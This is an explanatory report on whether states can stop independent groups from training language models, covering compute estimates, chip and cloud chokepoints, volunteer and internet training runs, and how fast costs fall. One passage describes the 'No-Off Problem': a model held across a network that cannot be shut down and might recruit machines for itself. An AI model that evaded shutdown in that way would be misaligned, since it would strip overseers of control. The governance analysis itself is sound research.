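# Whether governments can stop non-state groups from building large language models, and why formal international coordination on AI development is hard

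## What it takes to build a language model, and where a government could step in

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It takes a run of words, works out how likely each possible next piece is, adds one, and repeats. ChatGPT is a language model with a chat window and other software around it, and the agents that now write and run code for their users are also language models with added software. The program contains a neural network, which is made up of many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of differing strength. Each strength is a number called a parameter or weight. A small model has a few hundred million weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. Training sets the weights automatically, and anyone who gets a copy of the finished weights file has the model.

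Governments have reasons to want a say in who builds large language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, lists cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and an eventual loss of human control among the risks. If a government banned certain models on such grounds, it could enforce the ban more easily against large AI companies, which are easy to locate, than against non-state groups. Here, non-state groups are the non-profits, volunteer networks, small companies and ideological movements that belong neither to a government nor to the big developers. Whether the law could reach these groups, and whether that would matter if a rival government allowed the same models, depends on what it takes to build one.

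### From raw text to a working model

Training starts from random parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. Pretraining a modern model takes trillions of tokens, and for large commercial models it can take months, according to the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Fine-tuning changes its behavior by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This is much cheaper than pretraining and typically takes minutes to hours for one new task. In distillation, a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one by training on examples the stronger one produced.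 Running the finished model is called inference.

The size of a training run has a standard measure. One arithmetic operation on a computer is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP in a run is its training compute, C. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The six is roughly the number of operations each parameter requires for each training token. The forward pass through the network takes two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP, usually written 6e22. INTELLECT-1, which a small company trained over the internet, had this many parameters and training tokens. It is the worked example in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by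 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI.

How big is that in hardware? The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers, as the trade outlet PPC Land reported them, contain an example of a model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, and came to 6.5e23 FLOP. At that rate 6e22 FLOP is about 34,000 chip-hours, or a hundred H100s for two weeks. The largest known run, by Epoch AI's estimate, is xAI's Grok 4 at around 5e26, which at the same rate would keep 100,000 H100s busy for four months. (Companies rarely publish these totals, so figures for frontier models, those at or near the highest ability of their time, are mostly outside estimates.)

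The formula needs a correction for many recent models, which use a "mixture of experts". The network in these models contains many specialised parts, and a small router selects only a few of them for each token, so N should include only the active parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion per token takes roughly as much compute to train as an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model on the same text, though all 100 billion must still be held in memory. An official who estimated training compute from the size of the published file would therefore guess far too high.

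More compute buys less and less. Van Duijn and colleagues give a formula that Hoffmann's team fitted to more than 400 models in 2022, where L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of language itself, which no training removes. With 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.03. A thousand times the compute, split evenly between a bigger model and more text, lowers the loss to about 1.81, a drop of some 11 per cent. So a group a thousandfold behind in compute still gets a model that reads and writes passably. But loss is an unreliable guide to ability. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a dispute over whether skills such as multi-step reasoning appear suddenly as models grow or only look sudden because of how researchers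 score them. On either account, a small gap in loss can go with a large gap in what a model gets right.

A group can use the same compute to train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more. With 6e22 FLOP, it could train a model with 22 billion parameters on about 450 billion tokens, close to the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's team found best for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model for longer instead, because it takes less compute to run. This is probably the better choice for a group with little hardware of its own.

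The formula leaves out the work done before the final training run, when developers try ideas at small scale, generate artificial training text and train models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that this other work made up most of the R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Copying others does not seem to remove the expense, since Epoch AI reports that the two Chinese companies, which follow others' work, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. But they are trying to compete, and a group content to repeat an old, published recipe might spend far less.

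### Chips, power, text, people, money

Building a frontier language model takes so much money, electricity and computing power that nobody does it in secret from their own government. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research and training compute, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. OpenAI's computers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

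Training text and basic know-how, by contrast, are widely available. Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away copies of billions of web pages, and the Allen Institute for AI has published the cleaned text used to train its own models, along with the code. Few people have the skill to push the frontier forward, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, which argues that governments should preserve the option of halting AI development. Repeating what is already known takes much less skill. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues includes a class exercise in which students build a small chatbot from scratch, including pretraining.

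This contrast is the main argument for controlling chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the inputs by how easily a state can detect, withhold and count them, and by how few suppliers there are. Compute scores high on all four. Data and algorithms score lower because files are easy to copy. Talent also scores lower because it is hard to measure and civil liberties rightly limit how a state may control it. The paper also recommends leaving small-scale computing alone to protect privacy. That is sensible, but it means the most promising tool in AI policy deliberately exempts much of what a small group would do.

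### Three things that "building a model" can mean

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model from scratch takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Only a few organisations have that many, and even the richest, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of their hardware and rent the rest. A state with authority over the companies that rent out the chips could feasibly, it seems, stop a non-state group from training such a model. For now, the main obstacle for these groups is the price.

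Training a trailing model from scratch, meaning a capable one some months or years behind the frontier, might take a hundred chips for two weeks, which would be inconspicuous. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents (units of one H100's computing power) at the end of 2025, so such a run would occupy less than one part in 150,000 of it. Most of that capacity probably serves users other than the frontier developers. A state might notice a run of this size through sales and rental records, but is unlikely to notice it through its electricity use. Whether the state should care depends on how dangerous a trailing model is, which changes as the field advances.

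A group can also alter a model with open weights, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. The most expensive work has then already been done. Common fine-tuning methods train well under 1 per cent of the parameters, and in a 2023 experiment described by van Duijn and colleagues, 1,000 carefully prepared examples were enough to make a pretrained model good at following instructions. The resulting model can run on a single cluster of a few chips. No authority can recall weights once they are published, so a state that wants to prevent this has to act before publication, and on the developer rather than the group it is worried about. It may not have long to act. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI judged that abilities that appear in frontier models are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

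Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, blurs these distinctions a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. The leading model's weights need not be public for this. But because distillation requires an existing model to imitate, it can bring a group closer to the frontier but not past it.

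### Who might want to

Open-science non-profits build models for others to study, and they publish everything. Because they have staff, funders and a registered office, they are easy to hold to a law and the least likely to defy one. Small companies can be held to a law in much the same way because they want customers and investors. Volunteer networks pool computers that belong to many people, sometimes paying the owners in cryptocurrency, and often because they believe no single firm should own the technology. Their members can be spread across a dozen countries. The categories overlap, since some of the best-known networks are projects of small companies.

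A political or religious movement would presumably want a model that answers according to its doctrine. Fine-tuning a public model would usually be enough for that, so it has little reason to pay for pretraining unless it distrusts every existing model or expects the supply of open weights to end. Criminals want a tool that does not refuse their requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds criminal groups actively using general-purpose AI in their operations, but using a model is very different from training one, and for most crimes the cheaper option of relying on an existing model is enough.

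### Where a state can act

A government could intervene at many points in the industry. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 9,700 organisations, found by starting from 36 model developers and searching public documents for their suppliers, partners, investors and customers. The count still misses private deals. For this report, the possible targets fall into six kinds.

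- Chip makers: a state can decide who may buy advanced chips, because one company, TSMC, makes the large majority of them, using machines that only ASML builds.
- Cloud providers: a state can oblige the firms that rent out computing to identify their customers, record what they use and cut off those who break the rules.
- Data centres: a state can register and inspect large sites, whose demand for power and cooling makes them hard to hide.
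- Developers: a state can require a licence, tests or reports from whoever trains a model, or forbid the training.
- Publishers of weights: a state can ban or set conditions on release, so long as it acts before the first download.
- Users: a state can punish harmful use afterwards, if it can find the person responsible.

The targets toward the bottom of the list are more numerous and harder to see. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on use alone cannot prevent the worst harms, since a copy of a model runs on little hardware and thieves can steal unpublished weights. Cloud providers have drawn particular interest as monitors because governments already use banks to watch for money laundering and airlines to check passengers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell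 a large training run from ordinary use and add up its compute, without reading the customer's code. Their scheme covers only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so it would miss the two-week run on a hundred chips.

No single state holds all six either. TSMC is in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands and Nvidia in the United States. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. The paper adds that a machine's location does not determine who owns or uses it, since customers can rent it from abroad. The United States could do a great deal alone, but it could not stop a developer in another country from publishing weights, and customs checks do not cover downloads. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on adoption by many states,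 because otherwise the work would move to wherever oversight is weakest.

A volunteer network or a movement refused at home might need only one state outside the agreement, provided that state has chips to rent or lets people publish what they like. A large state that slows its own developers also risks falling behind a rival that does not. Barnett concludes that almost no restraint will last unless each side can check on the other. Such checks require an agreement between governments that distrust each other and both want the technology.

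## Models that independent groups have trained

Independent groups have pretrained language models since 2020. They have mostly published the weights and much about their methods. Their models have stayed well behind those of the largest companies.

### Volunteers with donated chips

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service, which anyone could join. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open projects, traces the group's founding to OpenAI's decision not to release the weights of GPT-3, its largest model at the time. The members, who worked unpaid, wanted to make a public equivalent. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, recall that most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning.

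The group released models with 1.3, 2.7, 6 and finally 20 billion parameters, still well short of GPT-3's 175 billion. The last of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, was the largest English language model that the public could download when it came out in 2022. The volunteers also published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text that many other developers later used. Their chips and money came from donors, including Google's TPU Research Cloud, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, and the start-up Stability AI. Labour was a more persistent problem than chips or money. Phang and colleagues describe members who were keen at the start of a project and then drifted off, or delivered their share late.

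### Groups that pooled computers over the internet

Later groups tried to avoid depending on one big donor by spreading the work over many owners' machines. Prime Intellect, a small company, trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 this way in 2024. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) say that 30 independent suppliers of computing joined and left during the run, with up to 14 clusters on three continents working at once. They present the model as evidence that large-scale training "is no longer confined to large corporations".

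INTELLECT-1 was still a weak model. It scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects where random guessing scores 25 per cent. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a year older and trained with only somewhat more compute, scored 41.7 per cent, although the two were close on several easier tests. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute. INTELLECT-1's weakness was therefore probably due more to the modest size of the run than to training over the internet.

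Nous Research, another small company, used about five times as much compute on Consilience 40B and got a weaker result. When a rival team tested the 40-billion-parameter model, it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 2.9e23 FLOP. It scored 24.2 on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. That score isn't final, because the checkpoint came from the project's first run and the project was still going. But it does suggest that a group can gather a substantial amount of compute and still get the training method wrong.

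Pluralis Research comes closest to the popular idea of training models on home computers that people lend. Most training over the internet puts a complete copy of the model at every site, which excludes anyone without a powerful machine. Pluralis splits the model between participants, so each person stores only a piece of it and can use a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI reports that the company trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network.

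The team that tested Consilience had built Covenant-72B, the largest model trained over the internet when its makers described it in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8e23 FLOP. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience had accepted only approved participants, but Covenant AI, the company behind this model, let anyone join and rewarded them through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with about 17 in an average round.

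Paying strangers attracts cheats, so the company ran software called Gauntlet, which tested whether a sample of the submitted updates made the model better or worse at predicting text. It also compared how much an update helped on the text its sender was supposed to use with how much it helped on other text. If the update helped more on the other text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, and Gauntlet lowered that participant's score.

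Anyone could join the network in principle, but Covenant AI expected each participant to bring at least eight B200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. The network was therefore open mainly to businesses and unusually well-equipped enthusiasts.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. Covenant's fine-tuned chat version beat Meta's on a set of competition mathematics problems, with 26.3 per cent against 10.7, but did worse on a set of hard reasoning tasks, with 55.0 against 63.2. These results put Covenant-72B two to three years behind the big companies. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, similarly judges that the model would have pleased its users in 2023 or 2024 but looks a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

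Covenant AI left Bittensor a month later, in April 2026. It accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping personal authority over a system advertised as having no one in charge, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves, who had earlier co-written the Gauntlet paper with members of the Covenant team, replied that he had no power to suspend the network's payments, The Block reported in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

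The dispute matters for enforcement because, if Covenant AI is right, a government could have cut off the run's funding by pressuring one man. If Steeves is right, the government would have needed another way to stop the run, perhaps by pressuring Cloudflare, the large American company whose rented storage every participant used to exchange updates.

### Marin's 535-billion-parameter run

Marin used about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B and trained conventionally, with one pool of fast chips and a salaried staff. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford University in 2024, hoping to match Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with one whose data and code were public as well as its weights. Google lent the chips. Hall recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that their model equalled or beat Meta's on 16 of 19 tests.

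Training the next model, which had 32 billion parameters, went less smoothly. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that Marin had one full-time employee and that a single person kept the run going on most days, and presents this as good news for small teams. But Hall remembers borrowed chips that Google could take back at any moment, sudden jumps in the loss, and a model that "somehow limped across the finish line". Hall concluded that one person using whatever computing was available had gone about as far as possible. Marin then joined Open Athena, a non-profit that aims to bring frontier AI to universities, and grew from one full-time employee to ten.

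In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (September 2026), Open Athena announced a gift of compute from the foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. The gift was used to train a mixture-of-experts model on 18 trillion tokens of text. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token.

The team training Marin 535B-A23B had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from 15 July and wanted the best model it could get by December. Dial, who led the design, allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 for mishaps (*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026). Because of the deadline, the team asked each week whether spending another week making the software faster would make up for the training time lost. It also avoided designs far from those it had already tested in two runs of about a twentieth of the size.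 The month of trials revealed some serious faults, including an arithmetic error that affected roughly one run in ten and occurred only once in 10,000 steps in those runs.

After that, Hall says, the run was almost boring. The system recovered by itself when hardware failed, and the team never set up an alarm to wake anybody at night. Hall missed the whole lead-up to the launch, first on a family holiday and then ill with chikungunya, but the others carried on with little disruption. Dial reports that pretraining finished on 5 November 2026, nearly four weeks before the planned date of 1 December.

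The formula for training compute, with active parameters only, gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (23 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This is a quarter of the 1e25 threshold at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a fortieth of the 1e26 threshold in California's law on frontier developers. It is about 25 times the 1e23 that the European Commission uses as a first sign that a model is general-purpose. Using all 535 billion parameters in the calculation would give 5.8e25 and wrongly place Marin well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The correct figure is still not far below that threshold, since the same chips would have passed it if they had run for about 320 days instead of 80.

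| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's estimated compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | 8,300 |
| Marin Snowball | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2e23 | 4,200 |
| Consilience 40B (as tested) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | 1,050 |
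| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5e24 | 200 |

Early in the run, the team published a forecast of the finished model's score on Paloma, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The forecast was based on runs 300 times smaller. The team's two previous large runs each landed within 1 per cent of the predicted loss, so there is reason to trust such forecasts. However, a forecast of text prediction is little direct evidence of whether the model can write a working program.

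Snowball, Marin's previous model, is a better guide, though it took a twentieth of the compute. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, rates it about equal to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size. If the new model does equally well for its size, it will trail the best open models by about a year and the best closed ones by more. Dial did not expect to beat them. In Dial's account, a model meant to be everybody's first choice is worth little unless it matches the state of the art, while one built to come close loses value only gradually as its quality drops.

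Fine-tuning may hold Marin back more than pretraining does. Feuer writes that very little good public data exists for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards success, and that the public software for it is immature compared with the frontier companies' own. Other new labs buy private data from brokers and hire large engineering teams. Marin made over 100 fine-tuned versions of Snowball before choosing one, with help from researchers at Berkeley and at the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany. The computing for fine-tuning is cheap, but the know-how seems harder to get than the recipe for pretraining.

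Another small company, Magic, has shown how much a better pretraining recipe can save. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that Magic trained for about $4 million and that predicted text better than every publicly available open base model (one that has not been fine-tuned). Going by Magic's comparison with GPT-3, the run took around 1.6e24 FLOP, less than Marin used. At the same price per operation, Marin's final run would have cost about $6 million. That is a lot for a volunteer network but not for a rich donor, a church or a successful criminal gang. The figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments, which Denain and Wu found can cost more than the final run at larger developers.

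### Why they build, and whether anyone could switch it off

Most of these groups give scientific reasons for their work. EleutherAI's members wanted a model that outsiders could use and study, so that companies could not hide the dangers of such systems. Open Athena argues that researchers cannot properly understand a technology they cannot take apart, and that academic work will fall behind private work if they only see frontier models from the outside. These are good reasons, but they apply to dangerous abilities as much as to useful ones. Phang and colleagues admitted this, and said they thought hard about each major release but could not vet everything people discussed on an open server, so they relied on members to be sensible.

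Prime Intellect and Covenant AI also aim to spread power by letting people who do not own a data centre help build large models. Alexander Long, who founded Pluralis, has taken this idea furthest. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) expects the cost of training to leave frontier models in the hands of a few corporations and states. Long argues that companies that now publish weights will eventually stop, because they cannot keep giving away work worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Volunteers cannot replace them, since even the largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, peaked at about a three-hundredth of the capacity of the chips that Meta alone planned to have bought by the end of 2024.

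Long would therefore compensate people who supply computing with a proportionate right to use the model or sell access to it. That right has value only if nobody can take a complete copy of the weights, so the network would split them across many machines and run the model only inside the network.

According to Long, shared ownership of this kind would lower the risks from AI. People who own a model together have less reason to race one another. Public training data and design would make it harder to hide a flaw or a bias. Since no one would hold a complete copy, no one could remove the safeguards in private, as anyone can with open weights. Any change would need the agreement of many owners.

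The point about safeguards is the strongest of these, but it depends on people being unable to download the model's weights. In the best-known internet runs, Prime Intellect and Covenant AI published the weights, so anybody can download INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B and retrain it. The claim about racing looks weaker. It assumes that one network grows so large that everybody prefers to join it. Two networks of similar size would compete for chips and customers much as companies do. It is also unclear why owners who earn money from a model would be more careful with it than shareholders are.

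Long concedes a serious drawback, the "No-Off Problem" of the paper's title. The few people who control a company's servers can order its model shut down, but a model kept in pieces across a network keeps running as long as enough machines to hold it stay connected, and their owners lose income if they disconnect. A persuasive enough model might even recruit new machines itself. Long thinks outsiders could perhaps still sabotage a training run they considered dangerous, but that better checks on contributions would prevent this, possibly leaving no option milder than physically damaging communications. Gauntlet, which Covenant AI needed to keep out cheats, is an early check of this kind and would also hinder a regulator trying to interfere.

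No such system exists at frontier scale. In 2024 Long identified five technical properties that large-scale training by strangers would need, and found no system with all of them. Models with published weights already pose a simpler version of the problem because nobody can recall the copies, though each copy stops when its owner turns off the computer.

### Criminal and extremist models

The builders described so far had scientific or commercial aims and no reason to hide. The best-known models with harmful purposes came from people who adapted existing models instead of pretraining their own. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on several years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse, and then let the model post on the same board. In 2023 a seller on a hacking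 forum advertised WormGPT, a chatbot that would not refuse to write fraudulent emails. The security firm SlashNext reported that it was also based on GPT-J.

The Kilcher and WormGPT cases show that EleutherAI's motives gave it little control over how others used its model. Its members had hoped that a public model would expose the dangers, and these uses did expose some of them. Neither case shows what an organised extremist movement would do, because Kilcher was pulling a provocative stunt and the WormGPT seller wanted money.

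In both cases a free model was enough. A movement that had a reason to pretrain its own would need a team more like Marin's. Two examples from 2022 and 2023 are far too few to rule out that a movement has already tried this.

### What the large runs depended on

Nearly everything known about independent training comes from groups that chose to publicise their work. Marin, for example, published its loss curve live while the model trained. A group that worked in secret and failed, or succeeded and kept quiet, would not appear in the public record. The known models therefore establish a minimum for what a small organisation can do, but they can't be used to estimate how many have tried.

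EleutherAI and Marin both depended on a few suppliers. CoreWeave supported EleutherAI in its early years and housed Marin's chips in 2026, and Google lent chips to both projects. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) lists 152 open datasets behind Marin's latest model, but a handful of open-source labs supplied most of the text. A government that objected to these runs could probably have stopped them by writing to a few companies, which have lawyers and a lot to lose. Pluralis's volunteer network would have been harder to reach this way, but its model was much smaller.

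Independent groups depend on others for data and methods only until these are published. Marin has released the code that processed its training text, its list of sources and the details of its architecture. A group that wanted to repeat the training run secretly could start from those files, and would mainly need chips and a few people able to keep them working.

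## How fast the cost falls, and how far internet training can grow

Marin's 535-billion-parameter run used one-fortieth of the compute at which California's law on frontier developers starts to apply. Better methods could let the same compute produce a much stronger model in a few years, and volunteers might gather more compute by pooling chips over the internet. Researchers' estimates of how fast methods are improving have very wide error bars, and their estimates of how fast internet training is growing are based on a handful of runs.

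### Measuring the fall in compute

Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute a given ability takes. The simplest way to estimate how fast it improves is to pick one ability and compare the least compute any model needed to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition and found that by 2019 a model could match AlexNet, the landmark 2012 model, with 44 times less compute. The compute needed halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Hardware gains multiply this. At the original pace of Moore's law, chips would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years, which would make the same result nearly 500 times cheaper.

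Language models are harder to compare over time because tests wear out. A test that separates two weak models is useless for two strong ones that both get everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting models and tests on one scale:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of test b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Because the tests overlap, the fit makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. GPT-4, as OpenAI released it in March 2023, has an estimated ability of 1.60 on this scale,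 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The next step relates ability to training compute, F_m:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

The slope k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. Separating them is difficult, since more compute and newer methods usually arrive together. Ho and colleagues therefore looked at families of models that one developer had trained by the same recipe at several sizes. They had enough data for only three families, all Meta's, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. So the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of

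$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6.$$

The answer depends exponentially on k, so a small error in k changes it a lot. Meta's LLaMA 2 family on its own gives a fall of 4× a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× (no improvement) to 50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

They also had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large runs, because they had too little data to check. This assumption is most problematic for independent groups, which train at 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP, because some of the best new methods quite possibly only help at 1e26 FLOP.

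### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

Barnett gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for the fall in required compute. The low end comes from studies that measure the compute needed to reach a fixed level of text prediction. Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a fall of 2.7× a year. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which collects such estimates, also cites one of 3.2× a year, based on the cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on a hard science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

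Prices without that correction have fallen by 9× to 900× a year. These figures partly reflect better chips, changes in what companies charge, and inference savings from small models that developers trained for longer or distilled from big ones, so they don't measure the fall in training costs, although people sometimes quote them that way.

The high end comes from an essay on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. It takes the first model to reach a given level of ability and estimates how much less compute later models needed to get there. One critic objected that the developers of some of those first models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had used extra compute to make up for poor methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The critic wanted separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude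 or Gemini. The reply was that the compute needed still falls by roughly 16× to 26× a year at levels of ability where the inefficient models don't affect the estimate. But later models may also have been trained more on the tests.

The objection is fair as a point about scientific progress, but the catch-up figure may be more useful to a regulator. Officials are likely to base a compute threshold on the first model that showed some dangerous ability. If that model used more compute than it needed, the threshold will be too high from the start.

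### What this does to a threshold

Suppose a model needs 1e26 FLOP today. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, the time until the same ability needs only F FLOP is

$$t = \frac{\ln(10^{26}/F)}{\ln r}.$$

For a hundredfold fall, to 1e24, that is 4.2 years at 3× a year, 2.6 years at 6× and 1.1 years at 60×.

| Training compute (FLOP) | For comparison | Years at 3× | Years at 6× | Years at 60× |
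|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 | EU threshold for presumed systemic risk | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2.5e24 | Marin 535B | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 1e24 | A hundredth of today's requirement | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 4.8e23 | Covenant-72B | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 6e22 | INTELLECT-1 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The hundredfold fall brings a training run from a large company's budget to a rich individual's. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at about $3 million at 2025 prices, or some $42,000 a chip. On its assumptions about speed, one rack could perform about 1e24 FLOP in 100 days. In practice, Marin's chips of the same type ran at less than a third of that rate, so three or four racks is a safer guess, at around $10 million. A run of 1e26 FLOP would need a hundred times as many racks. Renting is cheaper for a single run. At the price per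 operation that Magic paid, 1e24 FLOP costs about $2.5 million.

Barnett argues that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for the large clusters they monitor, and that eventually a dangerous model would fit on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, control through compute would probably no longer work. Barnett rates this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse, and harder to reverse than the spread of chips. A state can try to collect hardware, but it can't make researchers forget a method.

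The table assumes that whoever trains the model uses the best methods of the day, but independent groups often do not. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, scored about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained with roughly 8e23 FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given score fell by even 3× a year, Covenant should have needed about a twentieth of Meta's compute, but it used more than half. Training over the internet accounts for some of the excess, but probably not most of it. Marin's Snowball did far better, roughly matching OpenAI's gpt-oss with a quarter of Covenant's compute. Independent groups do benefit from better methods, but unevenly, and a group without Marin's staff may benefit much less.

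### What the large companies have disclosed

Outside estimates of frontier training compute now look too high for at least one company. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that some took much less and that the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and also reported that Anthropic has advised regulators since June to lower their threshold to 1e25 FLOP.

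The usual comparison with Grok 4 therefore exaggerates how far behind independent groups are in compute. Covenant-72B used 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, but only about 200 times less than a Claude model trained with 1e26 FLOP. The same figures suggest that independent groups are further behind in methods than people had assumed. Anthropic keeps most of its methods private, so other groups can't adopt the efficiency gains from them.

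The news alarmed some people who had hoped to control AI by counting chips. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for most proposed agreements, because small clusters that nobody monitors may already be close to dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3e26 FLOP, and that methods new in 2026 cut the requirement threefold. A copy made with those methods would still need 1e26 FLOP, which no independent group has come near. This estimate rests on guesswork about one company's products, but it raises the right question, because a low compute total is bad news for a threshold only if the resulting model is dangerous.

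A model's published total can also understate the compute another group would need to repeat the result. Besides experiments, it may leave out the compute used to train a larger model from which the developer distilled this one. A group without that larger model to learn from would need more than the published number. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

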